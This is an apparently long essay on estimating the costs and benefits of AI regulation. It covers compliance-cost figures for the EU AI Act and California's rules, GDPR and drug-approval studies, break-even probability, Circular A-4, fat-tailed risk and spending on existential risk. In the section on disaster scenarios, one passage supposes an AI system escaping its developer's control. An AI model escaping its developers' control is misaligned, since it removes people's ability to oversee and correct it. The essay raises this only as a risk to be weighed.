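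Mueller was partly right, because a new start-up is less likely than an established company to have a quality management system, and much of the argument about innovation concerns start-ups. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller apparently reached his figure of up to €400,000 for a small business by adding the highest set-up cost to one year of maintenance. But a start-up would pay for the set-up only once, however many products it sold. The high cost for some start-ups also does not justify applying the 17 per cent figure to every AI system in Europe.

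Other analysts divided the cost by different figures. *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), reworked the calculation for small and medium-sized firms and, in one scenario, divided the cost by spending on research and development instead of the market value of AI. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) expressed the cost for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as a percentage of the total investment needed to build them. When the cost is fixed, the choice of figure greatly changes the percentage. A €300,000 cost is 30 per cent of a €1 million project and 0.3 per cent of a €100 million one.

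The Parliament Magazine's later article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still used the larger number in its headline after the correction, but its text gave different figures for a company with 50 workers: €320,000 to €600,000 at first, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

Even a perfect estimate of compliance costs would not show how much innovation Europe had lost. Mueller's press release predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent, but a 17 per cent compliance cost need not reduce investment by a similar amount. Suppose compliance raises the cost of building a high-risk product from €170,000 to €199,000. A company that expects €250,000 in revenue from the product will still build it, at a lower profit. A company that expects €180,000 will not. The number of lost products depends on how many have expected revenue between the two costs, which the CEPS study was not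 designed to estimate.

### California's $3.5 billion

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that a package of draft privacy rules would cost the 52,326 businesses covered $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 per business, and an average of $1.0 billion in each later year. Some of the rules apply to automated decisions, such as those a company makes with software when it hires or lends. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) did the underlying analysis in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

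According to comments published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, only $0.8 billion of the $3.5 billion first-year total was for the provisions on automated decisions. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.1 billion, updates to existing privacy rules for $0.4 billion and risk assessments for $0.2 billion. Citing the full $3.5 billion as the cost of California's AI rules therefore overstates that cost more than fourfold.

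The comments nevertheless argued that the estimate was too low because it included only wages and payments to contractors. It left out how businesses and consumers would respond, such as by abandoning a useful tool. That was a fair criticism, since foregone innovation would appear in those responses. But a company that drops a tool to avoid a $50,000 compliance bill presumably expects to lose less than $50,000 in profit, so the compliance cost is an upper limit on the company's own loss. Its customers could lose more, because they may have valued the tool far above what they paid for it.

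The 2024 estimate is also a poor guide to what businesses will pay under the final rules, because it describes a draft that the agency later changed. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the agency's board voted unanimously to seek comments on a version that cut back the rules on automated decisions and removed the regulation of AI.

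### Before and after

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the classic study of a rule's effect on innovation. American law already required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also required them to prove that a new drug worked. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before the change, and about 16 a year afterwards.

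Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions from the years before the law and used it to predict how many there would have been without it. The model predicted that introductions would have stayed at roughly their old level, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases would have, after allowing for the money they no longer spent on ineffective drugs.

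The main objection is that new drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, so the earlier trend may be a poor baseline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The threefold fall presumably had causes common to both countries, which leaves roughly a twofold fall that American rules might explain. But Britain had also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide, so regulation may explain part of its decline too.

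#### A third of the apps

Janßen and colleagues made a similar comparison for GDPR, tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, or 32 per cent, during 2018, the year GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. The researchers attributed both declines to the law.

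Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offered another explanation for the first change. Google was removing many apps from its store at about the same time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to run on newer versions of its software, and it was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. That looks much more like one company deleting apps in bulk than thousands of developers leaving separately. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost far fewer of them.

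The removal of old apps is therefore weak evidence of GDPR's effects. Google may have tightened its privacy requirements partly because the law was coming, but only Google has the data to show that.

The fall in new apps is better evidence. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out could not have caused. Kollnig and Binns's figures do not contradict this because they cover the total number of apps in each store, which can stay roughly the same if fewer new apps arrive and fewer old ones leave.

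But both stores serve the whole world, and GDPR covers any app that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that this made it hard to find apps outside the law's reach. Anything else that discouraged developers everywhere, such as a crowded market, would have produced the same fall. Kollnig and Binns also noted that Europe provided less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue. A law covering that share of the market probably would not halve the number of new apps worldwide, though a small developer with one app for all countries might abandon it entirely.

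### Studies with a comparison group

A comparison group shows what happened over the same period to similar firms that did not have to follow the rule. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used one in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021). Many French labour regulations apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, so a firm with 49 has a reason not to grow. If it invents something successful, it may have to hire more people and comply with all of these regulations at once.

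The researchers found that firms just below the threshold were markedly less likely to innovate, as measured by patents, than the pattern among smaller and larger firms would suggest. These firms also responded to rising demand for their products with fewer new patents than other firms did. The researchers used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the regulations were equivalent to a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced innovation by a little over 5 per cent. The loss was concentrated in small improvements, and the regulations did not appear to reduce radical inventions.

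The comparison is persuasive because a firm with 49 employees is much like one with 40 apart from its distance from the threshold. The estimate for the whole economy depends more heavily on the model. The method also needs many firms. State laws on frontier AI impose their heaviest duties above a revenue threshold too, but so few developers are near it that researchers could not distinguish a dip in their innovation from chance.

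#### Venture capital after GDPR

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman of 97,717 investments in start-ups between 2014 and 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent. The researchers put the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. The fall was largest for start-ups that handled a lot of data, as one would expect if the privacy law was the cause. Deals led by European investors showed no statistically significant fall.

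A relative fall can be hard to interpret. Suppose American investors made 100 deals a month in both Europe and the United States, and later made 95 in Europe and 120 in the United States. European deals would have fallen by 21 per cent relative to those in the United States, although Europe lost only five deals a month.

The comparison would also mislead if investors moved their money from one group to the other. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, Europe's total would be 18 per cent below the American total. But Europe would have lost only 10 per cent of its deals, and the world would have lost none. The shift would matter a great deal to a European government, but globally it would be mostly a transfer.

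The study is still among the better evidence on privacy rules because it compares places, periods and types of start-up. However, it measures investment rather than products, and the fall in investment became smaller over time as investors adapted, often by joining deals led by European investors. Two of the four researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, but that does not account for the pattern in the data.

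Other GDPR studies had similar findings. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites research covering 61 countries, which found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 per cent of profits and 2 per cent of sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT companies showed no significant decline. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, describes a study by Goldberg and colleagues which found that page views and online sales measured through Adobe's software fell by 12 per cent. Some of that fall may have come from visitors who refused tracking and so disappeared from the data without changing what they read or bought, which makes the law's effects harder to measure.

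There is less evidence about AI rules because many are too new to have had measurable effects. The GDPR results show that a broad rule can reduce investment and that small firms can suffer most. Applying the GDPR percentages to a narrower law, such as one on safety reports that doesn't affect most companies, would be risky.

### Putting a price on the loss

Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) estimated what Americans lost when regulators delayed new telephone services. Commercial mobile phone service began in the United States in 1983, and Hausman thought it could have begun roughly seven to ten years earlier. He estimated that the delay cost consumers tens of billions of dollars. He also estimated a loss of more than $1 billion a year from voice mail, which regulators kept local telephone companies from offering for about a decade.

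The estimate rests on consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. An economist first measures how strongly demand responds to price, then works out the price at which nobody would buy the service. A service that is not on sale in effect has that price.

If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, consumer surplus is spending divided by twice the elasticity. The elasticity is the percentage fall in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on mobile service, and a 10 per cent price rise reduces use by 5 per cent. The elasticity is then 0.5, and the surplus is $10 billion a year. With an elasticity of 0.25, the surplus would be $20 billion. These estimates are sensitive because they depend on what customers would do at prices nobody has charged.

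A delayed product is easier to study than one that never arrives, because economists can eventually see how many people buy it, but they still need to know when it would otherwise have appeared. Japan opened a commercial mobile network in 1979, only four years before the United States. With Japan as the baseline, the American delay was about half as long as Hausman supposed, though Japanese regulators may also have caused delays. The first phones were also heavy and expensive, so people in the 1970s would have gained much less from them than later customers did.

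Janßen and colleagues estimated the consumer loss from apps that developers never created. In their account, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. For example, if GDPR lowers an app's expected revenue from $50,000 to $45,000 and raises its cost from $40,000 to $47,000, a developer who would have launched it no longer will.

How much users lose depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they could predict perfectly, the law would remove only apps that few people would have used, but if success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that luck mattered a lot. They estimated how readily users would switch to similar apps, and concluded that in the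 long run GDPR would reduce consumer surplus from apps by 32 per cent and total use by 30.6 per cent.

If GDPR caused only half of the fall in new apps, the loss would be much smaller. The researchers also used the number of ratings an app received to estimate how much people used it. They noted that their measure might miss privacy benefits that are valuable to society but that consumers do not appreciate. Their 32 per cent is therefore an estimate of the loss alone, which they presented for policymakers to weigh against other goals.

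### What each law admits

Circular A-4 warns federal agencies that a rule can be costly if it slows the invention or adoption of new technology, for example through approval delays or stricter standards for new facilities than for old ones. An AI rule that exempted every model released before a certain date could have a similar effect by encouraging companies to keep using old models.

The circular also says that technology can make a rule cheaper, and that an agency should allow for credible changes in technology over time, including the savings companies make as they learn to comply. If the price of storage fell by 20 per cent a year, the chatbot startup's $45,000 bill would fall to about $18,000 after four years. An agency would overstate the cost if it assumed constant prices, and it would miss the foregone innovation if it assumed no new products.

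An agency could base an estimate of lost products on a survey or a GDPR study, but it should explain how weak the evidence is and give the estimate as a range.

Memorandum M-25-36 requires less evidence when an agency repeals a rule, since the agency can describe in words the benefits it cannot quantify. OIRA's example is that lighter energy regulation would benefit the technology industry and increase AI innovation. An agency could cite such an effect without naming a product or an affected company. An agency defending a new safety rule would find it harder to include a similarly speculative benefit, since the memorandum's special considerations apply to deregulation.

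Under Section 5, innovation can be one of the "countervailing benefits" that the FTC must weigh against an injury to consumers. The Commission has the burden of proof, but a company would be wise to bring its own evidence of what a ban would remove. The Commission had no such evidence when it withdrew the Rytr order for burdening innovation.

Under *Pike*, a product that nobody launched could count as part of the burden on interstate trade if customers in other states would have bought it. Court records usually lack evidence of this, so Ramaswamy and Perault suggest that states run pilot programmes, in which companies work under modified rules for a limited time and the state reports the effects on costs and innovation. Several states could also try different designs at once and compare results.

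*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that AI safety rules must slow innovation, and cites figures from a programme in which Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. Firms that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the programme cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. But such a programme is useful as evidence only if its participants resemble the companies outside it, and a firm that can win a place and finish the tests is probably stronger than average, so investors might have preferred it anyway. A state could avoid this problem by choosing participants at random from the eligible applicants. Their results would then be better evidence about AI regulation than any of the cost models.

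### When rules help innovation

A rule can also lead to products that would not otherwise exist. Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), which he wrote with Claas van der Linde, describes Dutch flower growers who faced strict limits on pollution from pesticides and fertiliser. The growers began to raise flowers in water and rock wool instead of soil, and to reuse the water. This reduced pollution and improved the quality of the flowers.

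Economists objected that companies should not need a law to make them adopt a profitable method. Companies do overlook good ideas, so Porter's examples are plausible, but a collection of successes does not show how often rules have this effect. The examples do show that counting only abandoned products is incomplete. A fair estimate would subtract the products a rule prompted from those it prevented.

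Rules may also attract customers and investors by making a market more trustworthy. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European crypto exchanges with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025, and found that the EU's regulation of crypto-assets raised venture funding for the European companies by 7 to 9 per cent a quarter. Funding rose by 14 to 17 per cent for established companies but did not change significantly for young ones. This is consistent with investors trusting licensed companies more. However, American regulators sued several large crypto exchanges in 2023, which may have reduced investment in California and made Europe look better by comparison.

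Brookings argues that uncertainty about regulation harms innovation more than regulation itself does. If so, a clear but demanding rule could be better for start-ups than a vague one. The argument also applies to a law that preempts "undue" state rules. Until courts decided which state laws survived, a start-up would not know whether to build the systems those laws required, and it might postpone its product.

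Finally, a safety rule may prevent an accident that would set back a whole field. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration suspended the university's other gene therapy trials, and investment and research in the field slowed for years. Stricter supervision might have prevented both the death and the slowdown. A baseline that assumes uninterrupted innovation and no accidents therefore overstates how much innovation a safety rule prevents.

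The size of the loss from an accident is as hard to establish as the loss from a rule. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. But electricity companies had already begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand grew more slowly than they expected and building costs rose. Even without the accident, they would probably have built far fewer reactors than they had planned.

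## Expected loss and break-even when a disaster is improbable

The gene therapy death and the Three Mile Island meltdown had already happened when people began to argue about how much harm they had done. No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, so officials who want a rule to prevent one must estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, and the FTC's commissioners in effect used this method to judge LabMD's exposed patient file.

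### The break-even probability

Take a rule that costs C dollars a year and removes a share r of the yearly risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of L dollars. If the disaster has a probability p each year, the expected loss is p × L without the rule and (1 − r) × p × L with it. The rule's yearly benefit is the difference, r × p × L, so it is worth its cost when

r × p × L ≥ C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which this holds, which analysts call the break-even probability:

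p* = C / (r × L)

If a disaster would kill 1,000 people, the loss L is $13 billion at $13 million per death, a little below the value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation uses. If the rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent one such disaster in ten, r × L is $1.3 billion and the break-even probability p* is about 7.7 per cent a year, or one disaster every 13 years. If the disaster would kill a million people, the loss is $13 trillion and p* falls to about 1 in 13,000 a year, or 0.15 per cent over twenty years.

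Break-even analysis is useful even though it does not show how likely the disaster is, because people who disagree about p may still agree on whether it is above or below p*. Suppose one expert thinks the yearly probability is 1 in 100 and another thinks it is 1 in 5,000. Both should reject the rule if the disaster would kill 1,000 people, and both should accept it if the disaster would kill a million.

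A rule usually reduces the risk of disasters of several sizes, and the analyst adds up the benefits. Suppose the same rule cuts by a tenth both a 1-in-50 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of a million deaths. Each reduction is worth $26 million a year, so together they cover about half of the $100 million cost.

### Which input matters most

Doubling the cost doubles p*, and doubling either the loss or the share of risk removed halves it. The inputs differ mainly in how well anyone knows them. The table starts from a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, for which p* is 1 in 1,300 a year, and varies one input at a time.

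| Input | Range | Break-even probability per year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $50 million to $200 million | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 650 | 4-fold |
| Value per death | $8.1 million to $20.1 million | 1 in 810 to 1 in 2,010 | 2.5-fold |
| Share of risk removed | 1% to 50% | 1 in 130 to 1 in 6,500 | 50-fold |
| Number of deaths | 1,000 to 10 million | 1 in 13 to 1 in 130,000 | 10,000-fold |

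The number of deaths moves the answer most. The value per death, which economists have studied for decades, moves it least.

The share of risk removed probably deserves more attention than it gets, because a rule that does nothing to prevent a disaster is worthless however terrible the disaster would be. Nobody has a record of AI disasters that rules prevented, but an analyst can break the estimate into steps. A duty to report safety incidents helps only if a smaller incident comes before the disaster, the company reports it, and somebody acts on the report in time. If the chances of those steps are 50, 60 and 30 per cent, the duty removes 9 per cent of the risk. The three figures are guesses, but people can debate each one separately.

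### What Circular A-4 requires

Under the 2003 text of Circular A-4, which agencies now follow again, an agency must formally analyze uncertainty for any rule with yearly economic effects of $1 billion or more. It has to estimate a probability for each range of possible costs and benefits, often by running a computer model thousands of times with different inputs. For smaller rules, it can usually change one assumption at a time and report how the result changes.

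The 2003 text also rejects worst-case estimates as a substitute for this work. An agency cannot calculate an expected loss from a worst case, which shows how bad an outcome could be but not how likely it is. When an agency cannot quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends break-even analysis.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), a revision since withdrawn, worked through an example with two unknowns: how many absences a pollution rule prevents and what each missed day is worth. The rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $190 million, so it needs another $10 million in benefits to break even. Pollution also makes 100,000 people miss two days of work or school a year. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of those absences and each day is worth $50, half of them at $100 a day, or a tenth at $500. An official who cannot estimate either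 figure exactly may still be confident that the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

The 2003 circular also covers the value of waiting, since an agency may learn something during a delay that changes its decision. Suppose a rule would make companies spend an unrecoverable $500 million, and research due in two years has an even chance of showing that the hazard doesn't exist. Waiting saves an expected $250 million. If the hazard is real, the rule would prevent $50 million of harm a year, so a two-year delay would cost $100 million. The expected cost of waiting is half that, $50 million, so the agency should wait.

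The answer changes if the hazard is a disaster. Suppose that a real hazard would carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, and that the rule would cut that risk by a tenth. The rule would be worth $1.3 billion a year if the hazard is real, and two years of delay would cost an expected $1.3 billion, five times what waiting saves. In 2023 OMB added that postponing a rule may be especially costly when the harm is irreversible.

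### Risk aversion

The expected loss is the same for a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 1 per cent of people. Many people would consider the first much worse. They also buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout, because losing a house hurts them more than paying a hundred small premiums. Economists call this risk aversion. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should generally ignore risk aversion and explain themselves if they do not.

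In the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to take risk aversion into account where it mattered. It gave a formula for the certain payment that would be as bad as a risky loss, based on the assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. The table applies that formula, with OMB's default setting, to someone who earns $80,000 and faces a 1 per cent chance of losing part of a year's income.

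| Share of income at risk | Expected loss | Payment the person would accept to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $86 |
| 50% | $400 | $635 |
| 90% | $720 | $2,950 |
| 99% | $792 | $9,700 |

The adjustment makes little difference for modest losses, and OMB allowed agencies to omit it. For near-total losses, it multiplies a rule's benefit by four or twelve and would lower the break-even probability by the same factor. OMB also noted that a rule is worth more if it helps most when other things are going badly, as with spending on pandemic preparation.

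For catastrophes, the 2023 version suggested a form of break-even analysis that does not require an agency to estimate the original risk and the share of it the rule removes separately. An agency that can estimate the size of a disaster can report how far the rule would have to reduce its yearly probability to break even, which is the rule's cost divided by the loss (C / L). A $100 million rule against a disaster that would kill a million people would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 130,000 a year.

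LawAI, a research institute, had asked OMB to clarify that "important" effects include catastrophic and existential ones. It has also proposed an amendment instructing agencies to quantify such risks. The restored 2003 text contains neither the clarification nor the instruction.

### Fat tails

The expected loss also depends on how quickly the probability falls as the disaster gets bigger. The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. If the tail is thin, as it is for human height, the probability falls so fast that extremes hardly affect the average. If the tail is fat, the probability falls slowly, and a few enormous events can account for most of the expected loss.

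*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fitted a thin-tailed curve and a fat-tailed curve to the same evidence on how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Both gave a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the fat-tailed curve gave a 1.4 per cent chance of at least 10°C, about 20,000 times the chance under the thin-tailed one. The evidence could not show which curve was right, because nobody has observed such warming.

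The economist Martin Weitzman had reached a stronger conclusion two years earlier, which he called the dismal theorem. People have limited experience of extremes, so even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed curve, they have to estimate its width from little evidence. They cannot rule out that it is very wide, and averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat tail.

The other part of the theorem is risk aversion. Suppose an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much to people each time their consumption halves. The table shows futures in which consumption halves repeatedly, under two made-up distributions. In the thin-tailed one, each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. In the fat-tailed one, the chance of n halvings is 1 per cent divided by n³.

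| Halvings | Value of an extra dollar | Thin-tailed chance | Fat-tailed chance | Thin: chance × value | Fat: chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 2 | $16 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 | $0.016 | $0.02 |
| 3 | $64 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | $0.006 | $0.024 |
| 5 | $1,024 | 1 in a million | 1 in 12,500 | $0.001 | $0.08 |
| 10 | about $1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $0.00001 | $10.50 |

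Adding up the products in each of the last two columns, over every possible number of halvings, gives the value today of a dollar guaranteed in those futures. In the thin-tailed case the total settles at about 7 cents. In the fat-tailed case each halving eventually adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit, and people today should apparently give up everything they have to make the future slightly safer. The two distributions are almost identical for one or two halvings, the only cases anyone could hope to check against experience.

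*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) avoids an infinite expected loss by giving the survival of civilisation a large but finite value, much as agencies do for a statistical life. The estimated loss then depends heavily on that value.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only when the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. Many uncertain situations do not meet these conditions. The fat-tailed total in the table would be about 21 cents if consumption could halve at most five times, and about $16 if it could halve up to ten times.

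The result is no longer infinite, but it still varies eighty-fold depending on an assumption about conditions nobody has experienced. In a later paper, Weitzman made a similar point about the damage estimates in climate models. One well-known formula implied that 10°C of warming would cost 19 per cent of world output. If that loss came two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9 per cent a year until then instead of 2. With damage that mild, even a fat tail adds little to the expected loss, and Weitzman thought the formula should not be trusted at such temperatures.

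An AI disaster cannot kill more than the whole population, so the expected loss among people now alive is finite. However, almost all of that expected loss may come from the least likely outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

### When nobody can defend a probability

Analysts face deep uncertainty when they cannot defend any probability, or even any distribution of probabilities. Daniel Farber, a Berkeley law professor, argued in *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet, 2022) that this had been a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and that OMB's 2003 guidance on it was vague. He thought agencies could borrow from decision science and from the federal regulation then governing uncertainty in environmental impact statements, though he accepted that no consensus method existed.

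One possible decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, has defended it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it would not itself be ruinous. Lawfare published a similar argument about AI, that a rule is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, even though its costs and benefits are uncertain.

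Strict maximin does not support that conclusion for most rules, however. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk leaves the worst outcome just as bad and adds $100 million in costs, so it fails under maximin. Maximin favours only rules that make the worst outcome impossible or less severe, such as a cap on how much damage a system can do before it shuts down. Because only the worst case counts, maximin would also justify an enormous cost for a slight improvement in that case.

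A margin of safety is more practical than calculating expected loss. Engineers who expect a bridge to carry 40 tonnes may build it to carry 80, without calculating the probability of every overload. A regulator who thought that AI models became dangerous at a certain level of skill in biology could likewise require safeguards at a lower level. The cost of a wider margin is usually easier to estimate than the probability of disaster, and the regulator can narrow the margin as evidence accumulates.

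Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that frontier AI poses a harder problem than missing probabilities, because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like before they estimate how often a new drug will cause it. With AI, there may be harms that nobody has thought of.

One proposal would have a group write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already does something like this for terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers could estimate the damage from the buildings and employees nearby, although no such attack had happened.

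The exercise would probably work less well for AI. Underwriters know a lot about the value of buildings in Atlanta, but they would have little basis for estimating how often an AI system would escape its developer's control. The scenarios would still give a regulator a loss to put into the break-even formula. They might also lower some estimates, since people who write out each step of a disaster sometimes find that one of the steps is implausible.

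### The argument from lost benefits

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues against regulating AI to prevent existential disasters, meaning those that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. His objection is that regulation would sacrifice the technology's benefits. The argument needs three premises:

1. The disaster is speculative, and nobody can show that it is likely.
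2. The benefits of AI, such as better medicine and help in preventing other disasters, are large.
3. Regulation would delay or prevent a significant part of those benefits without reducing the risk by much, partly because developers in other countries would carry on.

The usual reply to the first premise is that an unknown probability may not be small. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a government from acting against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. But the principle does not specify how much a state should spend or what to do when a precaution creates its own risks, whereas the break-even formula at least produces a figure to debate.

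The second premise is strong. Some of AI's benefits have already arrived, and although critics can reply that others are only predictions, a regulator who counts speculative disasters should count speculative cures too. The lost benefits belong in the numerator of the formula, along with the cost of compliance. If a rule costs companies $100 million a year and deprives the public of $10 billion a year in benefits, the break-even probability for a disaster that would kill a million people rises from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 130.

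The break-even point can also be calculated in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, the pause would be worthwhile at a 10 per cent risk of extinction but not at 1 per cent.

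That calculation leaves out the fact that people who live through the pause would still get the cures, a year late, while extinction would end the benefits of AI along with everything else. Giving any weight to future generations further strengthens the case for caution.

The third premise is the weakest, because its truth depends on the rule. A year-long pause would delay cures, but a duty to publish a safety plan would barely delay them. The point about foreign developers is fair, and it affects r. If half of the risk comes from companies outside a rule's reach, the rule removes half as much of the total risk and its break-even probability doubles. This is a good reason to estimate r carefully, and perhaps to seek an international agreement, but it does not show that a cheap rule fails.

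The economist Charles Jones has studied how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth from AI. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If people who are already rich would gain little from becoming ten times richer, they should accept only a small risk, although they might accept more if AI also lengthened their lives. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that extends Jones's model, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

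### How much the risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, valued each American life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. If the risk would materialise over the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP on prevention every year, depending on how well the spending worked.

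Effectiveness matters a great deal. At about $86,000 of output per person, 5 per cent of GDP for twenty years also comes to about $86,000. The spending is worthwhile only if it removes at least 86 per cent of a 1 per cent risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP would have to remove about 17 per cent of it. (Both figures ignore growth and discounting.)

Jones's model allowed for different risks and returns to spending. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations. That is about $300 billion a year in the United States, or 3,000 times the cost of the $100 million rule.

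He compared this with Covid-19. By his account, the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of GDP, in the form of lost economic activity, to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million a life, eliminating that risk was worth $30,000 per person. The lost output came to about $2,500 per person, so the spending was worthwhile if it removed about a twelfth of the risk. Americans have therefore accepted costs of this size before, but the disease was already killing people then.

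The estimate's main weaknesses are that it depends on a probability about which experts disagree widely, and on the return to safety spending, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale. According to the Indian newspaper DT Next, Jones admitted that the question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". The value of a statistical life is also meant for small risks, and OMB warned in 2023 against applying it to very large ones. Spread over twenty years, a 1 per cent risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, about half the yearly risk that American loggers run at work. That seems small enough for the figure to apply, but a 10 or 20 per cent risk would not be.

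### Whether a tiny probability can justify anything

If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the loss, valued at $13 million a life, is about $104 quadrillion. The break-even probability for a $100 million rule that removes a tenth of the risk is then about 1 in 100 million a year. Nobody could show that the probability is lower, so almost any rule would pass. An advocate could defend a rule that cost a thousand times as much by asserting a probability of 1 in 100,000.

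*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such probabilities should not guide policy at all. It accepts forecasts for one year and perhaps five, but considers longer ones almost useless to governments, and it argues that estimates of extinction risk should start from the historical rate of zero. The point about long forecasts is persuasive, but the historical rate is much weaker evidence, because no generation could have observed its own extinction and none has lived with advanced AI.

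The $104 quadrillion figure is also suspect. It equals about 900 years of the world's output, so people could never pay it, and it applies the American value of a statistical life to everyone on Earth. If the loss were capped at ten years of world output, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in a million. Jones avoids the problem by asking what share of their income people would give up, which cannot exceed 100%.

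A rule's supporters should also have to show how it prevents the disaster. If it removes only a millionth of the risk, the break-even probability for extinction rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. A rule that can prevent a disaster by some remote route can probably also cause one by another, so advocates who rely on remote chances have to count both. For example, a duty to give outside auditors access to a model might remove 10 per cent of the risk by exposing faults but add 2 per cent by giving thieves more places to steal it, so the analyst should use the net reduction of 8 per cent.

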